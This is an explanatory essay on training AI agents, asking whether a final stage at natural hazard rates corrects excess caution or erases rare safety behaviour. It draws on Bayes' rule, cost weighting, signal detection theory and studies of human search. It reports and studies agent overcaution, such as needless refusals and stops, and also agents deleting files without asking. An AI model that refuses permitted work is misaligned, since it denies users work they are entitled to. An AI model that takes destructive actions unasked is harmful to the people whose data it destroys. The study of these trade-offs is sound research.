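# Ending agent training on natural-frequency data: does it correct excess caution or erode rare safety behaviour?

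## Why hazard-heavy training makes agents overcautious, and the proposed remedy

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, filling in forms and sending messages. A wrong action can do lasting damage, so developers often give agents safety training. The agent practises on hazards, which are situations where an available action would cause serious harm and the right response is to check, ask, choose another action or stop. Hazards can be far more common in safety training than in real use, so the agent may become too ready to stop. One proposed remedy is a final stage of training in which hazards are as rare as they are in real use. This might correct the excess caution, but it might also weaken the behaviour the agent learned in safety training.

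An agent that manages files for office staff might free disk space, merge duplicates and archive old projects. Some episodes (an episode is one task, from request to finish) contain a hazard, which is a chance to make a destructive mistake. For example, a "duplicate" folder might hold the only copy of a contract, or a clean-up script might follow a link into a shared drive. Suppose the hazard rate, the share of episodes that contain a hazard, is 30% in the agent's safety training and 1% in the office.

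Suppose that one warning sign, say a folder nobody has opened for a year, is present in half of the hazardous episodes and a tenth of the harmless ones. In 1,000 training episodes, the sign appears in 150 hazardous and 70 harmless cases, so an agent that stops whenever it sees the sign is right about two times in three. In 1,000 office episodes, the sign appears in 5 hazardous and 99 harmless cases, so the same agent would be right about one time in twenty. Stopping can still be the better policy if losing the folder would be more than about twenty times as bad as the interruption. Caution is proportionate when the agent stops because the expected harm from going on, at true hazard rates, exceeds the harm from stopping, and inflated when it stops, refuses or asks even though the true chance and severity of harm don't justify it.

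### Why developers enrich the data

At natural rates, an agent meets too few hazards to learn from. Ten thousand office episodes would give the file agent about 100 hazards of many kinds, such as overwritten drafts, wrong recipients, exposed passwords, and scripts that run in the wrong folder. Training also updates the model after each batch of episodes. With 32 episodes per batch and a hazard rate of 1%, nearly three batches in four contain no hazard. At 30%, a typical batch contains nine or ten. An enriched stage, in which developers make hazards much more common than in deployment, therefore provides the same number of hazards in a thirtieth of the episodes.

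Practice on ordinary tasks does not fill the gap. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, trained an agent that operates a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Before training, the model avoided harm in 5% of cases on OS-BLIND, a benchmark in which innocent instructions meet risky surroundings. After training on successful ordinary tasks alone, it avoided harm in 6.7%. A mixture that included 81 demonstrations of refusal brought the figure to 66.3%, and without those 81 it fell back to 13%. (The benchmark counts any run that does not end in harm, including one in which the agent simply fails.)

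Developers vary considerably in how much they enrich training data with hazardous cases. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set of 2,353 agent tasks, of which 2,000 are harmful, 235 sensitive and 118 (5%) benign. In the set that Kang and colleagues used, about a fifth of cases are risky or harmful. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a safety component that has a fixed 5% weight in the overall data mixture and combines harmless, grey-area and harmful tasks to counter over-refusal.

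### What excess caution looks like

An overcautious file agent may refuse to empty a temporary folder, ask for confirmation on each of forty identical duplicates, or stop halfway through an archive job and leave the project split between two locations. *AgentBoundary* (2026), a work on evaluating tool-using agents, counts an episode as over-refusal when the agent fails an authorised, harmless task and, at a point where a safe action was available, refused, stopped, gave a reply the user cannot act on, or avoided a safe step that the task required. The transcript must also contain evidence that the agent misjudged safety or permission, so plain incompetence does not count. An agent that asks forty needless questions and then finishes the job has not over-refused under this definition, so over-refusal rates probably understate how much overcaution inconveniences users.

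Even where the hazard is real, refusal is often the wrong response. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, gives three example requests from a benchmark of simulated tool use. A nurse wants a patient's medication dose raised but does not give the new dose; the agent should look it up in the records. A user with a full disk wants files deleted; the agent should spare the important ones. The third request is to dispatch a crew to a house fire, where refusing could be among the least safe things the agent can do. Kang and colleagues apply the same principle in their scoring rule, which multiplies a mark for finishing the task by a mark for never triggering the hazard. An agent that abandons a task it could have completed safely therefore scores zero, as does one that triggers the hazard.

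Too little caution is at least as common before safety training of this kind. Plaut found a "bias for action" in all 19 open-weight models tested. They typically acted at the first opportunity instead of looking for more information. Loye and colleagues describe a case close to the file agent's work, an ambiguous request to "clear unnecessary files". Most of the models they compared deleted files without asking, but the one trained with their method asked first, behaviour that any later training has to keep.

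### How the training works

Three methods recur in this literature. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect transcripts of good behaviour and adjust the model's weights to make it more likely to produce the words and actions in them. Every transcript affects the weights, so the proportion of transcripts that involve hazards determines how much of the training's total effect comes from hazards.

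Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons between outputs. In its most common form, direct preference optimisation, each comparison consists of an input, a chosen output and a rejected one, and training makes the chosen output more likely relative to the rejected one. A parameter limits how far the model may drift from its starting point. The comparisons are set in advance and stay the same as the agent changes.

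In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks itself, a scoring function grades the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) applies this to whole sequences of actions, so a single score affects when the agent checks, what it does next and whether it refuses. A popular variant has the agent try the same task several times (eight, in Kang and colleagues' work) and credits each attempt with its score minus the group's average. If all the attempts score the same, each gets zero credit and the agent learns nothing from that task.

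### Evidence that exposure raises caution

The cleanest dose-response result comes from prompting. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven models regular tasks after filling their conversation history with demonstrations, each a harmful request followed by a short refusal. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly refused none of the regular tasks with no demonstrations, 5.4% after three, 9.2% after five and 14.8% after twenty. Llama-3.3-70B's rate rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, but Qwen3-30B-A3B's rose only from 0% to 0.8%, so susceptibility differs widely between models. Unlike training, prompting doesn't change the weights, so the effect ends with the conversation.

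In the same experiments, however, agents became safer when the history held only ordinary tasks they had completed, with no safety content. Llama-3.1-8B avoided harmful actions in 5.7% of cases at the start of a conversation and in 57.8% after twenty ordinary tasks. A run of uneventful work within a conversation therefore does not make these models less careful, but this result does not show whether uneventful training would.

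The nearest thing to a test of how the training mixture affects over-refusal is an ablation in *AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on 18,749 examples, which paired harmful requests with refusals and benign requests with completed tasks, and then retrained it with parts of the data left out. Without the benign requests, the score on harmless tasks fell from 64.2% to about 35% and refusals of harmless tasks rose. Leaving out only about 4,000 general tool-use examples from other sources moderately raised both correct and false refusals, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the lower share of benign data. These results are what we would expect if the mixture sets how readily the agent stops. But the ablation tested only a few mixtures, and each removal also made the data smaller and less varied. Zhang and colleagues chose their final ratio of harmful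 to benign data from pilot experiments that they do not report.

Kang and colleagues varied the training data while holding the number of training steps constant. Their "safe continuations" are demonstrations in which the agent avoids a hazard and still finishes the task.

| Training mixture | Ordinary tasks completed | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and safe continuations | 53.2% | 13.0% |
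| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and more refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

The extra refusals lowered task success by about five points without preventing any more harm. This fits inflated caution, but the test measures finished tasks, not refusals, so some of the loss may have a cause other than caution. A modest number of refusals achieved most of the reduction in harm with almost no loss of task success, which suggests that the problem is having too many.

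*Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) reports that training a robot controller only on safe stops reduced its success on permitted tasks to zero in both test suites. *DataRx* (2026) varied the proportion of safety examples when fine-tuning chat models on mathematics problems. It found that better safety generally came with more refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The quality of the examples also mattered, since adding more data from one noisy safety dataset made the models less safe.

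A high hazard rate does not always do this much damage. With 85% harmful tasks in the mix, Loye and colleagues' reinforcement learning method lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a test of calling software functions correctly from 83.7% to 79.5%. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 57.6% and direct preference optimisation to 60.7%. Loye and colleagues reward helpfulness separately from safety, and they suspect that coarser rewards encourage overly conservative refusal. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the *AgentAlign* data, its score on multi-step tool tasks fell more steeply, from 64% to 17%. They describe the model as overly cautious and say it largely stops calling tools. However, these tests grade results, so the lower scores could also reflect a loss of skill at using tools.

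The model's ability matters as well as the data mixture. In early versions of Beam, replacing a 100-billion-parameter safety teacher with a 501-billion-parameter one cut over-refusal by nearly half with the data and recipe unchanged, while the pass rate on harmful requests changed by only 3.1%. Some apparent overcaution is probably a failure to tell hazards from safe cases, which correcting the hazard rate alone would not fix.

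### The remedy and its three possible outcomes

The remedy adds a final natural-frequency stage, whose hazard rate matches the rate that developers expect in deployment. The file agent would first learn from the 30% data what a destructive mistake looks like. It would then train on several thousand more episodes, 1% of which hide such a mistake, and this training would favour finishing jobs over stopping needlessly.

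Suppose that after the enriched stage the file agent stops at 95% of hazards and also at 20% of harmless episodes. In 10,000 office episodes, that makes 95 justified stops and 1,980 needless ones. The hope is that ending on natural-frequency data will recalibrate the agent, so that it stops less readily but still distinguishes hazards from safe cases equally well. Needless stops might fall to 3% of harmless episodes, or 297. But the agent would also miss more hazards. Under the standard assumption that the signs of danger follow overlapping bell curves of equal width for hazardous and harmless episodes, it would now stop at about 73% of hazards. It would let 22 more through and spare the staff 1,683 interruptions. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a lost file does.

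A worse outcome is forgetting, in which later training on other data erases a learned ability or response. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when performance on the earlier material collapses. It can happen because old and new tasks share the same weights, so updates that improve the new ones may overwrite what the old ones needed. Here the risk is to rare-case safety behaviour, the correct response to a hazard that seldom occurs. The file agent might make the same 297 needless stops but halt at only 40% of hazards, missing blatant ones that it used to catch. The last stage would do little to correct this, because it has 99 harmless episodes for every hazardous one. Evidence on the size of the danger is mixed. Plaut reviews chat-model studies in which even benign further training eroded safety, yet most of the safety gains in Plaut's own agents persisted through later training for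 helpfulness.

The stage might also change very little, and the file agent would go on refusing to empty temporary folders. In reinforcement learning, this could happen if the agent refuses a harmless task in all eight attempts, because all eight then score the same and the method that Kang and colleagues use gets no training signal from them. The content of the ordinary data may be another reason. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to harmless features that accompany harmful requests in the training data, so that the model comes to refuse whenever those features appear. Mixing in a general collection of benign instructions left over-refusal high, but benign examples that contained the same features reduced it, even in much smaller numbers. If the file agent has come to associate the word "delete" with danger, ten thousand episodes of renaming and archiving may not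 weaken that association, even if their hazard rate is accurate.

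## What a lower hazard rate should change in theory

An ideal learner that moved from the training data, with its 30% hazard rate, to the office, with its 1% rate, would change only some of its decisions. Which ones would depend on how common hazards are, how strongly the evidence points to one, and how much worse the harm would be than an interruption.

### From hazard rate to probability

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest in odds. The odds of a hazard are the chance that there is one divided by the chance that there isn't, so a hazard rate of 30% means prior odds of 30 to 70, and a rate of 1% means 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio of a cue is its frequency in hazardous episodes divided by its frequency in harmless ones. The rule is then:

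posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

For the folder that nobody has opened for a year, the likelihood ratio is 5. In training, the posterior odds are 5 × 30/70 = 2.14, a probability of 68%. In the office, they are 5 × 1/99 = 0.05, a probability of 4.8%.

Now suppose the agent compares the folder with the rest of the disk and finds no other copy of the contract, a result 1,000 times as common in hazardous episodes as in harmless ones. The probability of a hazard is then 99.8% in training and still 91% in the office.

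Lowering the hazard rate from 30% to 1% divides the odds of a hazard by about 42, whatever the cue. The order of episodes from most to least suspicious stays the same, so the ideal response to a new hazard rate is pure recalibration. However, the probability of a hazard given a particular cue does depend on the rate. For a hazard that occurs once in 10,000 episodes, a cue with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 gives a probability of only 9%.

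### Adding the cost of harm

Suppose that stopping carries a loss of 1, an unprevented harm carries a loss of H, and stopping prevents the harm. If the probability of a hazard is p, the expected loss from continuing is p × H, so the agent should stop when p × H exceeds 1. The threshold for p is 10% when H is 10, and 1% when H is 100.

| What the agent sees | Chance of hazard in training | Chance of hazard in use | Better choice in use, H = 10 | Better choice in use, H = 100 |
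|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recently opened folder | 19% | 0.6% | Go on | Go on |
| Folder unopened for a year | 68% | 4.8% | Go on | Stop |
| No other copy of the contract | 99.8% | 91% | Stop | Stop |

At the training rate, stopping is the better choice in all three rows and at both values of H. Even a recently opened folder has a 19% chance of a hazard at that rate, because half of the hazardous episodes lack the warning sign. An agent perfectly adapted to the enriched data would stop at every folder, and its caution would become excessive only once it moved to the office.

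Whether stopping at the unopened folder in the office is inflated caution thus depends on what the folder might hold. Stopping is probably too cautious if the folder might hold spare copies of holiday photographs, but probably not if it might hold signed contracts. Elkan (2001) makes the same point with credit cards in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. A bank can rationally decline a large transaction that is most likely legitimate, because the loss from approving a fraudulent one grows with the amount.

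The agent can often check for a hazard before deciding whether to stop. Suppose a check adds a loss of 0.1 and always reveals whether there is a hazard. In the office, with H at 10, the average loss at an unopened folder is 1 for stopping, 0.48 for going on, and 0.15 for checking and stopping only if there is a hazard. At a recently opened folder, the average loss is 0.06 for going on and 0.11 for checking, so checking isn't worthwhile. At the training rate, checking is the best choice for both. The ideal agent would therefore go from checking every folder to checking only the unopened ones.

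### Which decisions can change

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives a general condition under which the frequency of a situation in training doesn't matter. The paper studies reinforcement learning agents whose training over-represents difficult situations with features the agent can't see. For example, a driving agent that meets too many icy roads in training then drives slowly in fair weather. The value of a policy after a given history (everything the agent has done and observed so far) is an average over the possible hidden states, weighted by their probability given that history. If the history leaves only one possible state, the average has a single term, so the frequency of that state in training no longer matters.

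The argument assumes shared support, which means that any situation that can occur in deployment can also occur in training, and vice versa. Shifting the training distribution can then change the best policy only where the history leaves the hidden feature uncertain. Once the file agent has conclusive evidence that a folder holds the only copy of a contract, it should spare the folder whether such folders are common or rare.

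When the agent is uncertain, a lower hazard rate can change its decision, but doesn't always. If the only choice is to stop or go on, the decision changes when the threshold, 1/H, lies between the two probabilities, one for training and one for the office. For the unopened folder these are 68% and 4.8%, so the decision changes only for harms between about 1.5 and 21 times as bad as a stop. An agent with H at 100 should therefore stop in both settings. The missing copy of the contract is also uncertain, but both its probabilities are so high that the decision stays the same for any harm more than 1.1 times as bad as a stop.

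After a natural-frequency stage, an ideal learner would stop less often in ambiguous cases and as often as before in clear ones. Real agents can be compared with this prediction. If an agent starts to miss blatant hazards, the lower hazard rate does not justify the change.

Jiang and colleagues demonstrate the condition in a game where the agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana, without knowing which is correct. The apple is correct 70% of the time, for a reward of 3, and the banana 30% of the time, for a reward of 10. The banana is therefore the better choice, with an average reward of 3.0 against 2.1, unless the apple is correct more than 77% of the time. A training schedule that let the apple's share vary produced the worst agent. When Jiang and colleagues fixed the share at 70% but still let the schedule vary the number of rooms, the agent learned to solve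 more complex levels. The agent can see how many rooms it has crossed, so over-representing long levels did not bias its choice of fruit. By the same reasoning, developers could fill the file agent's training with blatant hazards without giving an ideal learner reason to distrust ordinary folders.

A finite natural-frequency stage can lack shared support in practice because rare hazards may never appear in it. If a hazard occurs on average once in 10,000 episodes, a stage of 5,000 episodes has a 61% chance of never including it.

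The other is that an agent can do well on average and still handle rare cases badly. Jiang and colleagues point out that training directly on the deployment distribution yields an agent that is close to the best on average, which is a weaker guarantee than being close to the best in every situation. With H at 10, the penalty for missing a hazard is 9 more than the penalty for stopping. At a hazard rate of 1%, an agent could fall short of the ideal by 0.05 per episode, a twentieth of the penalty for one interruption, and still miss more than half of the hazards that the ideal agent would catch. At 30%, an agent with the same shortfall could miss only about 2% of them.

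### Oversampling also acts as a cost weight

In terms of odds, the agent should stop when the likelihood ratio × the prior odds × (H − 1) exceeds 1. Hazard rate and severity affect this rule only through the product of the prior odds and H − 1, so making hazards more common in training has the same effect on the ideal decision as making each one more severe. Raising the hazard rate from 1% to 30% multiplies the prior odds by 42, which has the same effect as multiplying H − 1 by 42.

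Elkan proved the general version for classifiers. To make a learning method that normally decides at a probability of 50% act as though its threshold were p*, developers should multiply the number of harmless examples by p*/(1 − p*). For H = 10, the desired threshold is 10% and the factor is one ninth, so developers could keep one harmless example in nine or show every hazard nine times. Some developers enrich their data with hazards because they want the model to treat a missed hazard as worse than a needless stop.

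A natural-frequency stage removes that weighting. Suppose the scoring deducts one mark for a missed hazard and one for a needless stop, which corresponds to H = 2 because a miss loses one mark more than a stop would have. An agent trained perfectly on the 30% data with this scoring would stop in the office whenever the chance of a hazard exceeded 2.3%, as if a lost file were about 43 times as bad as an interruption. After an equally perfect natural-frequency stage with the same scoring, it would stop only above 50%, so it would delete a folder that had a 49% chance of holding the only copy of a contract.

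If a lost file is about 43 times as bad as an interruption, the agent already behaves correctly after the enriched stage, and the last stage undoes this. If it is 10 times as bad, the right threshold is 10%, so the agent is too cautious before the last stage and too reckless after it. Training at natural frequency gives the right threshold only if the reward accurately reflects how bad the harm is.

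Rewards in published safety training seldom penalise a missed hazard more than an unnecessary stop. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into benign, malicious and sensitive, balances how often each class appears, and gives a reward of 1 for the correct kind of response and 0 otherwise. With that reward and a hazard rate of 1%, an agent that never stopped could earn 99% of the available reward. The paper's simulated user also answers requests for confirmation with a random yes or no, so the rate of denials the agent learns from is artificial too.

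Loye and colleagues compare their method with a version of this rule and with a reward of +1 or −1 determined by a separate safety model. Neither reward depends on how much damage an action does. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training chat models with a reward that combines a safety score and a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. A fully unsafe answer earns zero however helpful it is. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) partly weights its reward by severity. A safe answer earns up to 1.5 on harmful prompts and up to 0.5 on sensitive ones, but every unsafe answer gets a safety score of zero.

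The scoring rule of Kang and colleagues counts an abandoned task the same as a triggered hazard. This amounts to setting H = 1, where stopping never scores better than continuing. The rule suits their risky tasks, which always have a safe way to finish, and their reinforcement learning stage used only ordinary tasks. But if the rule were the reward in a natural-frequency stage where some tasks have no safe way to finish, it would teach the agent to risk triggering the hazard rather than stop.

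Supervised fine-tuning has no reward, so how bad each outcome is can influence the agent only through the demonstrations. Suppose the transcript writers know how each episode turns out, and show the agent stopping in the hazardous ones and finishing the job in the harmless ones. At natural frequency, 4.8% of the transcripts with an unopened folder would show a stop, and a perfect imitator would stop at about one such folder in twenty, chosen at random. Suppose instead that the writers show what a careful person would do with only the agent's information. With H at 100, every transcript with an unopened folder would then show a stop, and the imitator would learn to stop there at any hazard rate.

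### Correcting the probabilities directly

Some methods correct a classifier's wrong hazard rate without a further training stage. Elkan recommends training on the data as they come, then using the estimated probabilities to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Margineantu (2000), in *When Does Imbalanced Data Require Cost-Sensitive Learning?*, extends this rule to cases where class frequencies differ between training and use. In preliminary tests on an artificial five-class problem, two methods that used estimated probabilities this way beat one that weighted the training examples by cost.

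*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives a correction that leaves the model itself unchanged. It multiplies the classifier's probability for each class by the class's new frequency divided by its old one, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For the unopened folder, 68% × 1/30 gives 0.023 for a hazard and 32% × 99/70 gives 0.45 for no hazard, which rescale to 4.8% and 95.2%.

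If the new frequency is unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled cases. They correct each case's predicted probability using a first guess at the frequency, take the average of the corrected probabilities as the next guess, and repeat until the estimate stops changing. They trained neural networks on equal numbers from two classes of an artificial problem, then tested them on data where one class made up 10%. The correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% obtained with the true frequency. On a diabetes data set where the rarer class made up 20%, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 76.3%.

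However, the procedure estimated the 10% share at 14.7%, and Saerens and colleagues tested no smaller share. If an error of similar size raised the office estimate from 1% to 5%, the unopened folder would appear to have a 21% chance of being a hazard, and an agent with H at 10 would stop there needlessly.

The larger obstacle is that a language-model agent writes text instead of reporting a probability of hazard, and its tendency to stop is spread over thousands of possible refusals, questions and tool calls. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) provides the nearest equivalent to a classifier's output. It trains chat models to produce a special marker before refusing, so developers can adjust the refusal rate without retraining by setting a threshold on the marker's probability. If the file agent's marker gave the true probability of a hazard at the 30% training rate, the right threshold for the office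 would be 82% with H at 10 and 30% with H at 100.

A real marker would probably be miscalibrated, but it could still be usable. Elkan observes that some classifiers give probabilities that are too extreme but still rank cases correctly, and recommends finding the threshold by experiment.

Agents also act over many steps, so the hazard rate per action can be much lower than the rate per episode. If 1% of episodes contain a hazard, and it arises at one of 30 actions, only one action in 3,000 is hazardous. A cue with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 for that action then implies a 25% probability of a hazard, whereas using the episode rate as the prior would give 91%. A threshold applied only at the start of a reply also cannot catch a hazard that appears twenty actions later.

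Saerens and colleagues also assume in their correction that only the class frequencies differ between training and use, and that hazardous cases look the same in both, as do harmless ones. Safety training may break this assumption, because hazards that developers invent for training may be more obvious than those in a real office. The likelihood ratios would then differ too, and no adjustment of the prior could correct them.

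### Weighting the examples

Importance weighting makes the correction during training. It weights each example by its probability in use divided by its probability in training. For the file agent, a hazardous episode would get a weight of 1/30 and a harmless one 1.41, so the weighted hazard rate would match the office's. Developers who also want to account for the severity of harm can multiply these weights by a separate, explicit factor.

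Weighting adds noise, because a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the average. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) measures this noise by the average squared weight. For the file agent this is only 1.4, so 10,000 weighted episodes carry roughly as much information as 7,100 natural ones. They would also include 3,000 different hazards, each with a small weight, whereas 7,100 natural episodes would include about 71. In theory, weighting the enriched data therefore achieves the same average as a natural-frequency stage, with far more varied practice on hazards. This may not last in practice, because *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found that the effect of the weights on standard neural networks faded as training continued.

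Weights become much noisier if hazards can arise independently at every action, because the weights of successive actions multiply. Suppose 5% of actions are hazardous in training and 0.1% in use. The average squared weight is 1.05 for one action, 4.4 for an episode of 30 actions and about 19,000 for an episode of 200.

The same multiplication occurs when developers reuse old transcripts after the agent's behaviour has changed. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) shows, in a worked example, that the variance of the resulting weights grows exponentially with episode length, and that rescaling them does not remove the problem. In language models, every token (a word or part of a word) contributes a factor, as *VESPO* (2026) explains. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* compared a model's first-turn and second-turn behaviour on competition mathematics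 and found an average log ratio of 142, or a weight of about 10^62. These weights correct for a change in the agent's behaviour, not the hazard rate. An agent that relearns from its enriched-stage transcripts would need both corrections, and those transcripts don't show what would have happened if it had continued where it used to stop.

Jiang and colleagues' method, which uses no weights, keeps the hazard-heavy selection of situations but redraws the hidden features at each step, using their true probabilities given what the agent has seen so far. The agent then learns from the resulting reward and next state. The file agent could meet unopened folders as often as before, but only about 5% of them would hold the only copy of something important. Developers would need a simulator they can reset to any state and a reliable estimate of how often such folders hold the only copy in real offices.

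## Measuring whether an agent has recalibrated or forgotten

Suppose the file agent stops at 98% of hazards and 30% of harmless episodes after its enriched stage, and a natural-frequency stage then lowers the rate on harmless episodes to 15%. If the agent has recalibrated, it still stops at about 94% of hazards, but if it has forgotten part of what it learned, it might stop at only 80%.

Before the last stage of training, the agent stopped 3,068 times in 10,000 office episodes with a hazard rate of 1%. After it, the agent stops 1,579 times if it has recalibrated and 1,565 times if it has forgotten. These totals are almost equal because 99 in 100 episodes are harmless. Developers who track only the number of stops would see it fall by about half in both cases, and couldn't tell whether the agent now misses 6 or 20 of the 100 hazards.

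### Separating ability from readiness to stop

Signal detection theory, a framework for yes-or-no decisions, tells the two cases apart. It needs the hit rate, which is the share of hazards at which the agent stops, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless episodes at which it stops. (For an agent, "stops" can cover any correct response to a hazard, such as asking or checking.)

The theory assumes that every episode presents some evidence of danger. Hazardous episodes present more on average than safe ones, but the levels of evidence overlap. The agent stops whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. Sensitivity, or d' ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the averages.

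d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Before the last stage, z(98%) is 2.054 and z(30%) is −0.524, so d' is 2.58. The agent leans towards stopping when c is negative and towards going on when c is positive.

| File agent | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
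|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the last stage | 98% | 30% | 2.58 | −0.76 |
| After it, recalibrated | 94% | 15% | 2.59 | −0.26 |
| After it, with ability lost | 80% | 15% | 1.88 | 0.10 |

If d' stays at 2.58, an agent that halves its false-alarm rate to 15% can have a hit rate of at most about 94%, so a small fall in the hit rate is not evidence of forgetting. In the last row, the hit rate has fallen by 18 points, and the new cut-off accounts for only 4 of them.

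These measures describe what happened to the agent. Whether the office is better off depends on how bad a lost file is compared with an interruption. The recalibrated agent lets 4 more hazards through and saves 1,485 interruptions, which is worthwhile unless a lost file is more than about 370 times as bad as an interruption. The agent that forgot lets 18 more through for the same saving, which is worthwhile unless a lost file is more than about 83 times as bad. A last stage can therefore damage an agent's ability and still be an improvement if the agent was very overcautious before it, although recalibration alone would have been better.

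The formula for d' relies on the two bell curves having equal width. If the curve for hazards were 1.5 times as wide as the other, the same move from 30% to 15% false alarms would raise d' from 2.58 to 2.75 with no change in ability. If it were 0.7 times as wide, d' would fall to 2.36, which could be mistaken for mild forgetting. It is more robust to run each version of the agent at several levels of readiness, for instance by telling it in the system prompt to be more or less cautious, and to compare hit rates at the same false-alarm rate.

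### Rare targets in human visual search

Psychologists have used these measures for two decades to study how people search for rare objects. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues as the foundation of this work. Twelve paid volunteers looked for tools among semi-transparent objects on a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and about 30% when one display in a hundred did. The miss rate rose even though the volunteers received feedback and a points system stressed the importance of finding the tool.

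In 2007 Wolfe's group repeated the comparison with X-ray images of luggage. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes how members of the public looked for guns and knives, with the same 20 threats placed among either 40 bags or 1,000. People missed 20% of the threats among 40 bags and 46% among 1,000. False alarms fell as misses rose, and d' did not decline, so the volunteers could still tell threats from harmless objects but had become readier to call a bag clear.

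Later experiments mostly agree. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low target rate (1–30%) and a medium one (40–60%). Rarity shifted the criterion towards "absent" by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity differed by 0.13, with an interval that includes zero. The size of the criterion shift is less certain than its direction. Small studies reported larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of about 140 eligible effects came with usable data.

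Feedback after every trial made the shift in criterion larger. When targets are rare, people mostly get feedback that "absent" was the right answer. Training on natural-frequency episodes is similar because nearly every update rewards the agent for continuing, so a strong shift in its criterion would be unsurprising.

The 2007 study also tested ways to reduce the misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven, including pairing searchers and forcing slower responses. The only one that raised detection was placing short bursts of frequent targets with feedback between long blocks of rare targets without feedback. The effect carried over into the next low-rate block, but false alarms also rose, as they would if the bursts had only moved the criterion back. A short refresher on hazards might likewise bring back an agent's needless stops as well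 as its hits.

The human results show what recalibration without forgetting looks like, but they give little reason to expect it in a network. Volunteers know about knives from years of experience, and a few hours of searching suitcases without any will not erase that knowledge, whereas the last stage of training can overwrite what a network knows about hazards.

Some human misses are response errors. Fleck and Mitroff found that observers often knew a target was present but had answered too fast, and that they could correct many misses when given the chance. In a harder baggage search, observers still missed targets more often when they were rare, even with the option to correct an answer. Response errors of this kind have no clear counterpart in a network.

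People who rarely find what they are looking for give up searching sooner. An agent that rarely finds a problem could likewise run fewer checks before it deletes a folder. Its measured sensitivity (d') would fall, although it would still recognise the only copy of a contract if it looked. Developers can identify this by recording whether the agent checked, separately from what it did with the result.

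### How many hazards a test needs

At the 1% rate, each of Wolfe's volunteers had to search 2,000 displays to encounter 20 tools. Testing an agent at natural frequency also takes many episodes to produce a few hazards. 1,000 office episodes contain about ten. An agent with a 94% hit rate would catch all ten 54% of the time, and one with an 80% hit rate would do so 11% of the time.

If an agent catches 300 independent hazards without a miss, we can be 95% confident only that its true miss rate is at most about 1%. An agent with miss rate m has a (1 − m)ⁿ chance of catching n hazards in a row, and for n = 300 this chance falls to 5% when m is about 1%. Collecting 300 hazards takes about 30,000 natural episodes if the hazard rate is 1%, and about three million if the hazard occurs once in 10,000 episodes.

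Developers should test agents on test sets enriched with hazards, even when the last training stage uses natural frequencies. The hit rate is calculated only from hazardous episodes and the false-alarm rate only from harmless ones, so neither depends on how many of each the test contains. Developers can run 300 hazardous and 300 harmless episodes, then use the two rates to calculate the results for an office where 1% of episodes are hazardous. Each episode should start in a fresh conversation, since Sun and colleagues found that earlier tasks in the history change how cautiously an agent acts.

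In the worked example, 600 episodes would give a 95% margin of about ±0.43 on the change in d'. That is narrow enough to detect the fall of 0.70 but not a fall half that size. With 100 episodes of each kind, the margin would be about ±0.75, and the test could miss the forgetting.

Perfect hit rates also cause a problem, because z(100%) is infinite. Caruso and colleagues use a standard correction that replaces a perfect hit rate with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of targets. With false alarms at 15%, an agent that catches 20 hazards out of 20 gets a d' of 3.0, and one that catches 300 out of 300 gets 4.0. A developer who tests the agent on 300 hazards before the last stage and 20 afterwards could mistake the drop from 4.0 to 3.0 for forgetting. Test sets need hazards difficult enough that the agent misses some.

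A single hit rate can also hide the loss of one kind of hazard. If the agent still catches 94% of nine equally common types and none of a tenth, its overall hit rate is about 85%, which could be mistaken for a moderate decline across all ten. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) found that human searchers' detection rates fell steeply as individual items became rarer. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* (Association for Psychological Science) reports that players looking for 78 illegal items spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Hit rates alone don't show whether the players had a stricter criterion for those items or recognised them less well.

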